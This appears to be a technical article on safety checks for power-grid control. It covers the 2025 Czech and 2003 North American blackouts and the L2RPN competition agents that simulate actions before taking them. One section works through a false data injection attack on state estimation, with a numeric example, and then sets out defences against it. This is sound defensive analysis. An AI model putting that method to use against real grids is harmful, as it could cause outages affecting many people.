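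The dispatchers first looked for a topology action and found none that worked. They then simulated redispatch and concluded that it would take too long. At 11:59:44 they switched V208 off to save it from permanent damage. Three seconds later the coupler at Krasíkov opened, and 73 milliseconds after that the transformer, the last connection, tripped. The resulting island was short by about 1,800 MW and collapsed within 780 milliseconds, too fast for automatic load shedding to prevent it. ČTK's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* (2026), a report by the Czech news agency, says the outage affected around a million customers. They all had power again by 17:35.

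According to the operator, its dispatchers first simulated disconnecting V208 and judged from the result that it would solve the overload on the 220-kilovolt grid. The factual report describes simulations of redispatch but does not mention one of the disconnection. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a summary of the panel's final report in June 2026. The summary does not settle whether the dispatchers ran the simulation, and records only that disconnecting the line triggered the other two trips.

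If so, the outcome depended on which part of the result they looked at. For the same power, current is inversely proportional to voltage, so the 1,035 amperes on V208 correspond to about 570 amperes at 400 kilovolts. The coupler was already carrying up to 2,310 amperes. If all of V208's power moved to the coupler, it would carry roughly 2,880 amperes, the current at which its relay opens it after three seconds. This is only an estimate, since some of the power would flow through the transformer and the voltages were changing. A simulation might have put the coupler slightly below or slightly above its tripping current. Either way, the coupler would have been at around 144% of its normal limit of 2,000 amperes, so the action solved the problem on the 220-kilovolt grid but created one at 400 kilovolts.

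A greedy expert would not have done much better with these numbers, since the highest loading was 142.9% if it did nothing and about 144% if it disconnected V208. The two options differed in timing, because an overloaded line heats up and sags over minutes, whereas the relay on the coupler would act in three seconds. A check therefore needs to account for how far each element is above its limit, what happens at that limit, and how soon.

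Leaving V208 in service was dangerous too, because a sagging conductor can injure people. A third option would have been better. The regulator's working group, whose final report is ERÚ's *Pracovní skupina k vyhodnocení výpadku elektřiny ze dne 04.07.2025* (2026), asked the expert panel about two possibilities. The pumped-storage plant at Dlouhé Stráně was using power to pump water and could have switched to generating, and a gas-fired plant at Počerady was still hot from running that morning. The working group thought the gas-fired plant could have connected its gas turbines within 20 minutes, which is longer than the dispatchers took to decide. The pumped-storage plant looks more promising, because just stopping the pump would have reduced the area's demand.

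### Better models, or a bigger margin?

A loading of 98.2% leaves almost no room for error. ERÚ's working group considered requiring a margin by lowering the N-1 threshold from 100% to 90%, but rejected the idea. The lower threshold would have reduced the capacity available for cross-border trade, in conflict with EU law, made remedial actions much more expensive, and restricted construction work on the grid. The margin would also have been too small in this case. Bringing V208 down to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points of margin, but the real loading was 28 points above the forecast, and later 45.

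The working group preferred to extend the criterion to include the behaviour of generators, provisionally calling it N-1.X. ČEPS is to identify when losing a line is likely to cause the loss of a power plant as well, and then test those combinations. It began collecting generator data in the first half of 2026 and expects automated tools for the dynamic calculations in the second half of 2027.

Testing only the likely combinations makes sense because there are so many possible ones. The 2,869-bus grid that Hunkemöller and colleagues used has about 7.2 million pairs of outages, and testing them all for a single candidate action would take about 15 minutes on 80 processor cores. Testing every pair would still miss the Czech sequence, which combined outages of one line and several power plants.

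The accuracy of the new calculations will depend on the models of the plants. ERÚ makes N-1.X conditional on generators behaving predictably in a disturbance and on simulation models matching their real behaviour. This requires regular equipment tests as well as better software. The working group also wants the protection settings on older solar plants changed so that fewer of them disconnect at the same moment, which would make the grid safer and easier to simulate.

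Some of the missing information isn't available. Suppliers of reserve power can change which plants will provide it until 25 minutes before each quarter-hour. When a supplier pools many small units, ČEPS learns only afterwards which ones responded. ČEPS therefore considers it impossible to include these reserves in its N-1 calculations.

ČEPS will change how its control system displays the results of contingency analysis so that dispatchers can spot the important ones more easily. ČVUT FEL notes that the system already calculated the flows through busbar couplers. It tested the loss of a coupler only in the 15-minute cascade runs because the tests take a lot of computing, and the faculty considers more frequent tests feasible if ČEPS adds computing capacity. ČTK reports that the expert panel's final recommendations also cover data and model quality and support for operators' decisions. The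 panel wants tighter reliability standards in planning and more use of preventive measures such as redispatch, which would leave operators fewer decisions to make in the minutes after a fault.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The Czech dispatchers had an incomplete simulation, but in 2003 the staff of MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the American Midwest, had none for most of the critical period. A reliability coordinator monitors the grids of several companies and warns them of dangers they may not see themselves. MISO's companies included FirstEnergy in Ohio, where the blackout began. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004).

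MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied the starting point for its contingency analysis. Shortly after noon a line in Indiana went out of service, but the estimator's model still showed it as connected. The measured flows no longer fitted the model, so at about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large mismatch. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to look for the problem. The analyst found it and got a good solution at around 13:00, but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on.

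Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped, and the model showed it as connected too, so the estimator failed again. Finding the cause took until about 15:30. The estimator and the contingency analysis were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

Meanwhile FirstEnergy's grid was getting weaker. A large generator near Cleveland tripped at 13:31, and three 345-kilovolt lines followed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed at 14:14 without its operators realising, and they did not run their own contingency analysis after losing the generator. MISO was supposed to catch problems that FirstEnergy missed, but its other tool for monitoring important lines did not use live information about which lines were in service, so it failed to detect an N-1 violation on FirstEnergy's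 grid.

A working estimator alone would not have been enough. The first of the three lines tripped at about 44% of its rating, after touching a tree that had grown too close. A power flow calculation would have shown this line as safe even at twice the current. Contingency analysis could have shown how much each loss weakened the rest of the grid, and therefore when to act. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before the loss of a fourth 345-kilovolt line at 16:05, could have prevented the blackout. Operators are unlikely to take such a drastic step without a calculation that shows it is necessary.

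### How a simulation check fails

These cases, together with the German disturbance of 2006, cover five ways in which a check can fail:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The event is outside the tested set | A line and several power plants lost together, 2025 | Testing combinations that tend to occur together |
| A limit or a model is wrong | A tree under a line, 2003; the neighbour's tripping current, 2006 | Inspections, shared settings, comparing forecasts with measurements |
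| A static calculation misses a dynamic process | Plants changing their control mode, 2025 | Simulating the seconds after the event |
| The simulator has no valid input | Two lines with the wrong status, 2003; meters at the top of their range, 2025 | Showing the age and quality of the last valid state |
| There is no time | A cascade simulation due five minutes after the collapse, 2025 | Preparing responses in advance, running checks on demand |

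In the first three cases, the simulator still returns a result that looks the same as a correct one, so an automatic controller would accept an action based on it. The other two are easier to notice because the result is missing or late, but the controller needs a rule for what to do then. Rejecting the action can be unsafe. On 4 July 2025, it would have left a line at 143% of its limit. Using the last valid result is reasonable for a few minutes, but in 2003 it would have meant relying on a solution from before the generator and the three lines tripped.

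A controller can catch some of the silent errors by comparing simulated flows with measured ones after each action or outage. A gap like the one on V208, where the simulation gave 98% and the measurement was 126%, means that the model has missed something important and that further simulations from the same assumptions should be given little trust. In the Czech case, this gap was visible within a minute. It would not have identified the missing power plants, but a controller could have responded by running a new cascade simulation immediately.

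If a learned policy was trained in the same simulator that the safety check uses, their agreement is not independent evidence that an action is safe. Suppose the simulator always keeps generators at their scheduled output after a line trips. A policy trained in it never encounters a plant that drops out, so it can learn to run lines close to their limits. The residual check makes the same assumption, so it passes those actions. To catch the error, the check would need a different model, such as one that includes the generators' control modes, or a margin based on past forecast errors.

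### Falsified measurements

A policy and its simulator also usually start from the same state estimate. In an attack called false data injection, somebody falsifies the measurements used to compute that estimate. The policy may then output a bad action, and that action may pass the simulator's check.

State estimators do have a defence against bad measurements, which they need anyway because meters fail. In the DC approximation, the measurements z depend on the unknown phase angles x through a matrix H that describes the grid, plus some measurement error e:

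$$z = Hx + e$$

There are more measurements than unknowns, so the estimator finds the angles x̂ that fit the measurements best and computes the mismatch that remains, the residual z − Hx̂. If the residual is large, at least one measurement is wrong or the model is wrong. At MISO, the model was wrong.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get past this test. An attacker who knows H can pick any false shift c in the angles and add Hc to the measurements. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

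$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the same as before. The false measurements fit together as well as the true ones did, so the test has nothing to detect.

An example grid has three nodes, with a line between each pair, and all three lines have the same reactance. Generators feed nodes 1 and 2, and a town draws power at node 3. The line from node 1 to node 3 has a limit of 280 MW.

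| Measurement | True value | Falsified value |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from 1 to 2 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | 300 MW | 240 MW |
| Flow from 2 to 3 | 200 MW | 140 MW |
| Generation at 1 | 400 MW | 340 MW |
| Generation at 2 | 100 MW | 40 MW |
| Demand at 3 | 500 MW | 380 MW |

The true loading of the line from 1 to 3 is 1.07. If the attacker changed only that line's reading, to 240 MW, the estimator would detect an inconsistency, because with equal reactances the flow from 1 to 3 must equal the sum of the other two flows, which is 100 + 200 = 300 MW. The values in the last column are consistent both around the triangle and at each node, and they give an estimated loading of 0.86.

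Suppose a policy proposes an action that would move another 35 MW onto this line. Starting from the false estimate, the simulator calculates a flow of 275 MW, a loading of 0.98, so the action passes the check. The real flow would be 335 MW, a loading of 1.20. Simulating more candidates or more outages would not help, since every calculation would start from the same false state.

The attack is harder than the example makes it look. The attacker has to change five of the six measurements at once and know the grid's wiring and reactances. In a real grid with thousands of measurements, changing one angle affects only the readings near that node, but that may still be many readings. Full alternating-current estimators also make it harder to keep the false values consistent.

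Protecting some measurements narrows the attacker's options. The triangle has two unknown angles, because the third is the reference. If the attacker cannot change the readings for the flows from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3, those readings fix both angles, and a false value anywhere else produces a contradiction. In general, an operator needs to protect as many well-chosen measurements as there are unknown angles. For a grid with 2,869 nodes, that means protecting 2,868 measurements, which is expensive, so an operator may have to start with the lines where a false reading would do the most harm.

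Another defence is to check how the state changes over time. In the example, the town's demand appears to fall by 24% between one set of measurements and the next, which is implausible without an outage. Comparing the measurements with the demand forecast would reveal this even though the residual does not, but an attacker could introduce the change gradually. Learned detectors look for subtler patterns of the same kind, but they are usually trained on simulated attacks and may miss methods they have never seen. False alarms are also a problem, because genuine disturbances look unusual too. A detector that rejected the measurements on 4 July 2025 would have left the dispatchers without information when they most needed it.

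Topology actions can also expose false data. Changing the connections in a substation changes H, so false values that fitted the old grid will usually contradict each other in the new one, unless the attacker learns of the switching and adjusts them in time. The controller can also compare the flows it predicted for the new layout with the measured flows. Both tests come too late to stop the first bad action, but they can prevent the next one. To stop the first, the simulator needs at least some information that the attacker cannot reach, such as readings from separately secured meters on the most important lines. It is better to send these readings directly to the safety check than to rely on the policy to notice a discrepancy.

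## The power-grid competitions that gave agents a simulator

In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which teams write agents that run a simulated grid without human help. Like E.ON Netz's dispatchers in 2006, the agents can either calculate an action's effect before taking it or act without calculating. Among the competition entries that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed, only one, a joint winner in 2019, never used the simulator.

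### The rules

The first competition used a 14-bus grid and allowed only topology actions. The best documented competition was held with the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020 and attracted more than 300 participants. It ran on Grid2Op, the open-source software that RTE built for the series. Its organisers describe it in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021).

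Time in Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps, and a scenario in this competition lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. At each step the agent sees the state of the whole grid and can do nothing, change the topology or redispatch generators. Grid2Op then runs a full power flow calculation to produce the next state. A line disconnects automatically after three steps above its limit, or immediately if it exceeds 200% of that limit. An agent can reconfigure only one substation per step and must wait for a cooldown period before changing that substation again. If any load or generator loses its connection, the scenario ends as a blackout.

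There were two tracks. The robustness track used a grid with 36 substations, where a programmed opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The adaptability track used a grid with 118 substations, where agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional generation that they had not seen in training.

An agent that Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had entered in an earlier competition scored 58.21 without the opponent and 19.10 with it. Baidu's new agent, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71.21 without it and 61.05 with it. Some of that improvement came from a better training method, but the other two leading agents trained with the opponent also held up much better than the old one.

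The score for each week was −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for completing the week. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by reducing energy losses, but none earned any. The final score was the average over 24 weeks.

An agent that ran for more than 30 minutes scored −100. This limit probably covered all 24 weeks, which would allow an average of 37 milliseconds per step, enough for three or four power flows at 10 milliseconds each. Because only total time was limited, an agent could save time on quiet steps and spend several seconds on a difficult one.

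### What obs.simulate does

Grid2Op gives the agent each state as an object called an observation, usually shortened to obs. To test an action, the agent calls the function obs.simulate, which works as follows:

1. It copies the state of the grid, including which lines are out of service, how long each overload has lasted and which cooldowns are still running.
2. It replaces the present demand and generation with a forecast for the next step.
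3. It applies the candidate action to the copy, if the rules allow it.
4. It solves the power flow and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long.
5. It returns the predicted observation, the reward, a flag that shows whether the scenario would end, and information about errors such as a broken rule.

The agent can then test another action from the same starting point. Some environments also supply forecasts for later steps.

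The actual next step can differ from the prediction, mainly because the forecast of demand and generation may be wrong or the opponent may disconnect a line, which obs.simulate does not model. The simulation normally uses the same physics as the environment, and the agent knows the grid's state exactly. Real operators have neither advantage, as the Czech and North American cases show, so the competitions probably make simulation look more reliable than it would be in a control room.

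Grid2Op also has a Simulator class for testing an action under conditions the agent chooses, such as 5% more demand or the loss of a particular line. According to Grid2Op's *Simulator* documentation, the class ignores time: there are no cooldowns, overloaded lines stay connected and storage never runs down. Suppose a line has been overloaded for two steps and a candidate action would lower its loading from 1.15 to 1.05. With obs.simulate, the line disconnects and its current moves to the neighbouring lines. The Simulator class keeps the line in service at 1.05, so the agent has to treat the overload as a warning. The class is useful for N-1 checks, but an action that passes may still be against the rules at that moment.

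Grid2Op's documentation suggests using obs.simulate to choose among a short list of actions, for example the ones a neural network ranks highest. A basic version looks like this:

```
function choose_action(obs, policy, k):
    if highest line loading in obs < 0.9:
        return do_nothing

    candidates = [do_nothing] + the k actions policy ranks highest
    best = do_nothing
    best_loading = infinity

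    for action in candidates:
        predicted, reward, ended, info = obs.simulate(action)
        if ended or info reports an error:
            skip this action
        loading = highest line loading in predicted
        if loading < best_loading:
            best = action
            best_loading = loading

    return best
```

With k = 1, this compares the policy's proposed action with doing nothing, which would have exposed the problem with the busbar action at Landesbergen. With k equal to the number of possible actions, it is a greedy expert that tests them all. Testing all 66,918 topology actions on the robustness grid at 10 milliseconds each would take about 11 minutes, more than two steps of grid time. Over 97.9% of these actions belong to a single substation with many connections, and most are of little use. Every leading team cut the list to 1,000 actions or fewer.

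### The 2020 results

| Place | Robustness track | Score | Adaptability track | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu | 59.26 | Baidu | 51.06 |
| 2 | binbinchen (Huawei) | 46.89 | kunjietang, rule-based | 49.32 |
| 3 | lujixiang | 44.62 | lujixiang | 49.26 |
| 4 | djmax008 | 43.16 | djmax008 | 42.70 |
| 5 | tlEEmCES, rule-based | 41.38 | TonyS | 28.02 |

The top ten entries on each track all simulated actions before taking them. Of the top five on each track, four combined simulation with a learned policy and one was purely rule-based. The rule-based agent on the adaptability track simulated an ordered list of 200 actions and came second, less than two points behind Baidu. De Jong and colleagues regard the combination of learning and simulation as the competition's main lesson.

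Every leading team used the simulation, so the leaderboard does not show how much it contributed. A greedy search over a well-chosen list of actions was hard to beat. In 2020 only Baidu was clearly ahead, and only on the robustness track.

### How Baidu trained a policy around the simulator

Baidu's team describes its agent in Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*. The policy is a network with four fully connected layers that gives every action a probability. The agent takes the K most probable actions, 100 in the competition, and simulates each one. It removes those that break a rule and carries out the one with the lowest maximum line loading:

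$$a = \arg\min_{a' \in A_K(s)} \; \max_{l} \; \rho_l\big(f(s, a')\big)$$

Here A_K(s) is the set of candidates left after filtering, f(s, a′) is the state the simulator predicts, and ρ_l is the loading of line l.

So far this is the loop above with k = 100, but the training is unusual. A network normally learns by working backwards from the reward through each calculation to find how a small change in each weight would affect the result. The selection step makes this impossible. A tiny change in the weights alters the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the same 100 candidates and the same winner, so the reward does not change. When a candidate does enter or leave the set, the chosen action can change sharply. The simulator is also not built to pass gradients back to the network.

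Baidu used evolution strategies instead, which need only the final score. The program makes n copies of the policy, adds random noise to the weights of each, and lets every copy run the grid with the simulator and selection step in place. If θ stands for the weights, ε_i for the noise in copy i, σ for the size of the noise and r_i for the total reward of that copy, the update is

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha g$$

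where α is the learning rate. Suppose there are just two copies with opposite noise, ε and −ε, and they keep the grid running for 1,500 and 900 steps. Then g = (1,500 − 900)ε / 2σ = 300ε/σ, and the weights move towards the copy that lasted longer. With two copies this is a very crude estimate, so the method needs a great many trials. Each update took 10,000 scenarios and about an hour on 500 processors, and the policy became very good after roughly 100 updates. That is about 50,000 processor-hours.

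Baidu and the other leaders had been stuck at about 45 points. Marot and colleagues credit the evolutionary training with raising Baidu's score by 10 points in the last days of the competition.

Zhou and colleagues also varied K. With K = 1, where simulation has no influence on the choice, the agent performed about as well as earlier reinforcement learning methods, and its performance rose steadily as K increased. The improvement came partly from training and not only from testing more actions, because when policies trained with different values of K were all run with K = 100, those trained with larger values still did better. They had learned to propose good candidates for the simulator to choose from, which is a different task from ranking the best action first.

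In one December scenario, the opponent disconnected a major high-voltage line at 6 a.m. Baidu's agent made 20 changes over the next four hours, in sequences of three to five, and was the only agent to keep the grid running. The organisers considered some of these sequences superhuman, because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The agent then failed after another attack that a human could most probably have handled.

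### Searching several steps ahead

Baidu's agent simulates one step and relies on its training for the longer term. The agent that won the 2022 competition, built by the Austrian company enliteAI, learned from a search that looks further ahead. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes this agent, which adapts the method DeepMind used for chess and Go.

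The search builds a tree in which each node is a predicted state of the grid and each branch is an action. AlphaZero's rule for choosing which branch to explore next is

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after taking action a, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives it, N counts visits, and c sets the balance between the two terms. At first the search follows the policy's suggestions. As it visits an action more often, the second term shrinks and the simulated results count for more. The policy then trains on the search's choices, so the next search starts with better suggestions.

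Dorfer and colleagues made this computationally feasible in three ways. They cut 72,958 topology actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search used most often. They stopped each search once it had found enough ways to return the grid to a safe state for several steps. They also assumed that the current reward would stay about the same, instead of using a second network to predict long-term value. Training used 64 processor cores and one graphics processor.

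They then tested several ways of using the trained policy, in 520 simulated weeks on a 118-substation grid with an opponent:

| Agent | Steps survived | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19.2% | 8.9 ms |
| Policy's top action, not simulated | 50.4% | 13.4 ms |
| Best of all 2,000 actions, simulated | 61.1% | 153.3 ms |
| Best of the policy's top 25, simulated | 65.3% | 34.2 ms |
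| Tree search that sees the true future | 76.9% | 1,714.2 ms |
| Redispatch only | 74.5% | 31.0 ms |
| Policy's top 5, simulated with redispatch | 82.1% | 53.3 ms |

This is good evidence for a residual simulation check. Simulating 25 actions instead of trusting the first one raised survival by 15 percentage points and added about 21 milliseconds per step. Simulating all 2,000 took more than four times as long, and the grid survived for less of the time. The full search always takes the action that looks best one step ahead. The policy has learned from longer sequences, so it leaves out some actions that help now but cause trouble later.

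At these speeds, 24 complete weeks would take about 28 minutes with the top 25 and about two hours with all 2,000. Ignoring differences between the grids and computers, only the run with the top 25 would have met the 2020 time limit. The speeds are again averages over all steps, including the many at which the agent did not need to act. The tree search had access to the future demand and the opponent's moves, so it is more useful as an estimate of what topology actions could achieve with perfect foresight than as a realistic competitor.

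The best agent combined topology actions with redispatch. It calculated a suitable redispatch for each of the policy's top five topology actions, simulated each combination and took the one that left the least congestion. This cut the average amount of redispatch and curtailment (reducing wind or solar output) from 989 to 396 MW. The policy's first choice gave the best combination in only 65% of cases, so checking it alone would often have missed a better one.

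### Does the learned part matter?

Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, asked whether a careful rule-based agent could match a learned one. They started from Huawei's four-stage 2020 entry. The Teacher simulated every possible action in many difficult situations, and Huawei kept the 208 most useful ones. The Tutor was a greedy expert restricted to those 208 actions. The Junior network imitated the Tutor, and the Senior started from the Junior's weights and improved through reinforcement learning.

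The Junior's top choice matched the Tutor's action only about 37% of the time, but its top 20 choices included the Tutor's action in 92% of cases. Such a network would be a poor controller on its own, but it can reduce the number of actions to simulate from 208 to 20 while rarely excluding the Tutor's action.

Lehna and colleagues gave the greedy agent 300 more actions, selected for keeping the grid stable after the loss of a line. They also made it return substations to their original layout when the grid was calm and simulation showed that this was an improvement. They trained a new Senior with the same additions and ran each agent on the 24 weeks of the robustness track, with 30 different random seeds:

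| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Older expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Huawei's greedy agent | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Greedy, with N-1 actions | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Greedy, with N-1 actions and return to original layout | 48.90 | 4.67 |
| Learned agent with the same additions | 49.12 | 4.08 |

The last two are practically tied (p = 0.85). Both simulate before acting, so we can't learn much from this comparison about a policy without a check. It does suggest that a good list of actions and a few sensible rules account for much of the performance that people attribute to learning. Van der Sar and colleagues report similar results from the 2022 competition. The second-placed team searched 314 actions by brute force after failing to get better results with reinforcement learning, and the third-placed agent used no learning.

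The learned agent did make decisions faster than the improved greedy agent, as Lehna and colleagues showed by plotting the time for each decision. The greedy agent works through its sets of actions in a fixed order, starting with all 300 N-1 actions. The learned agent ranks all 508 actions together and simulates them in that order until it finds a suitable one, which usually happens sooner. Its speed advantage should grow on larger grids with more actions.

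The standard deviations also make small gaps on the leaderboards hard to interpret. If the same agent's score varies by about four points with the random seed, the 1.46 points between third and fourth place on the 2020 robustness track could easily be chance. Baidu's 12-point lead is much harder to explain that way. A learned policy may also depend on seemingly unimportant details of the simulator. Huawei's original Senior did badly on all 30 seeds under a newer version of Grid2Op, so Lehna and colleagues left it out.

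### The 2023 competition and later benchmarks

The 2023 competition repeated the 2022 setting, in which fossil fuels supplied under 3% of the energy. Van der Sar and colleagues reported in a May 2025 survey that an agent called LJN won and the consultancy Artelys came second. But Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) states that the company's agent came first on the private leaderboard, with 64.96 points against 64.11 and 60.82. Both agents built on the agent of Lehna and colleagues. Artelys' agent tries a topology action first, adds redispatch if that is not enough, and simulates its actions before carrying them out.

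Another part of the competition tested whether agents could cope with a change of simulator. Artelys trained its agent with a simple grid simulator, and the organisers then ran it on a more realistic one. Its score fell 7%, from 66.24 to 61.74, and recovered to 63.29 after some retraining. The small loss is encouraging, although both simulators modelled an invented grid.

Progress is hard to measure from year to year because each competition used different data and teams added their own rules. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark based on Grid2Op's main environments, is meant to fix this with standard tasks and a common set of rules, which its developers designed with grid operators to resemble human practice. Using the same rules for every method makes it easier to see what the learning contributes. Small grids also remain popular for experiments. For example, *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026)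 compares AlphaZero with earlier methods on the 14-bus grid from the first competition.

### Agents that ask for help

The organisers did not expect an agent to run a real grid alone any time soon, so their 2021 competition asked agents to warn a human operator when they were likely to fail. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) argue that operators have knowledge that is hard to put into a model, but that they cannot watch an automatic system constantly. If the system works well for weeks, operators lose track of what it is doing and then have to take over during an emergency. An agent that could predict its own failures would let them pay attention at the right time.

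Too many alarms would defeat the purpose, so the organisers gave each agent an attention budget α, which could not exceed 3:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min\left(3,\; \alpha_t + \tfrac{1.5}{288}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so an agent must go 16 hours without raising an alarm to regain enough budget for one. It cannot raise an alarm when its budget is below 1.

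The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout and named the right one of three areas. An alarm less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead did not count. For a lead time of T minutes, the published scores fit the formula

$$\text{alarm score} = 100 \times F \times \left[1 - \left(\frac{35 - T}{25}\right)^2\right]$$

with F = 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for a wrong one. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead therefore earned 64 points in the right area and about 43 in a wrong one. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week without a blackout earned the full 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total.

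The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Most of the missed blackouts came right after the opponent disconnected an important line, which left no time for a useful warning.

The winning agent used simulation to decide when to raise an alarm for help. A neural network predicted the effects of sequences of up to four actions, and the agent then simulated the most promising sequences. It raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up based its alarms mainly on whether overloads existed, and it used up its attention budget more often. A controller that already simulates several candidates can produce this kind of warning with almost no extra computation, because the simulations already show whether all of them fail.

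An agent has to simulate a sudden line loss before it happens to warn of it. Marot and colleagues tested this with two simple agents. Their alarm rule first reacted only when one line was out and another was overloaded. They then added N-1 simulations, which test the loss of a single line, for each line the opponent could attack. The number of weeks with a successful alarm rose from 14 to 21 out of 24 for an agent that took no actions, but only from 10 to 13 for one that simulated and took remedial actions. An agent that solves the easy problems fails in more complicated ways that are harder to predict. Marot and colleagues concluded that simple rules would not be enough and that agents might have to learn when to raise an alarm.

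The 2023 competition kept a version of this test, in which agents had to give an alert if they might not cope with losing a line in the next hour. Artelys scored 61.13 on this test and its closest rival scored 48.97, a much larger difference than in their overall results. The company thinks the interface between agent and operator is probably the most important problem to solve before real use.

Dorfer and colleagues built a demonstration of such an interface. When the grid leaves the safe range, the agent searches for remedies and shows the operator a ranked list. The operator can test each candidate in a load flow simulation, see whether the grid would withstand further outages, and confirm one. The list appears in less than a second, and operators in practice have between a few minutes and several hours to act, so nearly all of that time is left for their checks.

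## Adding simulation checks to a policy that imitates an expert

In 2024, De Jong and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how much simulation adds to a learned policy. They trained a network to imitate two simulation-based experts, then ran it with no simulation, with one simulation per decision, and with a full search when a line was over its limit. Two studies from 2025 extended this work to a larger grid and to grids that differed from the training data.

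### The grid and the experts

The test grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, five generators and 11 loads. De Jong and colleagues split 1,000 four-week scenarios into single days and reset the grid to its default layout at the start of each day. An agent completes a day if the grid can deliver enough power to the loads until midnight.

Both experts do nothing while every line's loading is below 0.97. Above that, the greedy expert minimises the highest loading on the current grid, while the N-1 expert tries to keep every line below 1.0 and prepare for the loss of a line. On the intact grid, the N-1 expert took 51,716 actions, twice as many as the greedy expert's 25,843, and 36% of its actions were immediately followed by another, compared with 7.5% for the greedy expert. The N-1 expert will choose a more robust layout even if a line stays above 0.97, so it often acts again at the next step.

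De Jong and colleagues trained a network on the N-1 expert's decisions on the intact grid and the greedy expert's decisions on grids with one of six lines out of service. They left out the days when an expert failed. The network had four hidden layers of 230 units and matched the expert's action in about 76% of test cases.

Many of the errors came from states that looked alike but had different expert actions. In a sample of 2,500 states, the network was right 93% of the time if the most similar other state had the same expert action, and 44% of the time if it had a different one. De Jong and colleagues suspect that missing forecasts are the cause. The experts' simulations used forecasts that the network's inputs did not include, so two states with identical inputs could have different best actions. The network also chose rare actions even less often than the experts did.

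### One network, four agents

All four agents use the same trained network and differ only in how much they simulate:

| Agent | Every line below 0.97 | Highest loading from 0.97 to 1.0 | Highest loading above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Does nothing | Network's action | Network's action |
| Verify | Does nothing | Network's action, if it passes one simulation | Network's action, if it passes one simulation |
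| Verify+Greedy | Does nothing | Network's action, if it passes one simulation | Greedy expert's full search |
| Verify+N-1 | Does nothing | Network's action, if it passes one simulation | N-1 expert's full search |

De Jong and colleagues added the check because the Naive agent sometimes lost a whole day through a single bad action. Verify rejects an action a, and does nothing instead, if

$$\rho^{\max}(a) > \max\left(\rho^{\max}_{\text{now}},\; 1.0\right)$$

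The check blocks an action that would both leave a line over its limit and raise the worst loading. It allows an action that lowers the worst loading from 1.30 to 1.10, even though a line is still over its limit, and one that raises it from 0.97 to 0.99, because no line is over its limit.

The rule can reject a helpful action when demand is rising. Suppose the worst loading is 1.02 now and will be 1.08 at the next step if the agent does nothing, while the network's action would hold it to 1.05. Verify rejects the action because 1.05 is more than 1.02, and the loading rises to 1.08. Simulating "do nothing" as well would avoid this, but it would require a second power flow.

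### What the added simulation buys

In the harder of the two settings below, a programmed opponent disconnected a line for four hours twice a day, choosing at random from the six lines that were out of service in the training data.

| Agent | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, unplanned outages | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 59.80% | 46.57% | – |
| Naive | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.57 ms |
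| Verify | 98.95% | 89.62% | 11.4 ms |
| Verify+Greedy | 99.85% | 93.76% | 32.9 ms |
| Verify+N-1 | 99.97% | 95.17% | 92.6 ms |
| Greedy expert | 99.73% | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert | 100.00% | 92.39% | 4.70 s |

More simulation helped the network in both settings, but with diminishing returns:

| Change | Added time | Extra days completed per 1,000, no outages | Extra days completed per 1,000, unplanned outages | The same, per 10 ms added |
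|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive to Verify | 10.8 ms | 27 | 33 | 30 |
| Verify to Verify+Greedy | 21.5 ms | 9 | 41 | 19 |
| Verify+Greedy to Verify+N-1 | 59.7 ms | 1 | 14 | 2.4 |

Without outages, the single check removes almost three quarters of the Naive agent's failures, leaving little for a full search to fix. With outages, it removes only about a quarter, because doing nothing often leads to failure on a grid that has just lost a line. The greedy search provides an alternative to doing nothing and accounts for the largest gain in the last setting.

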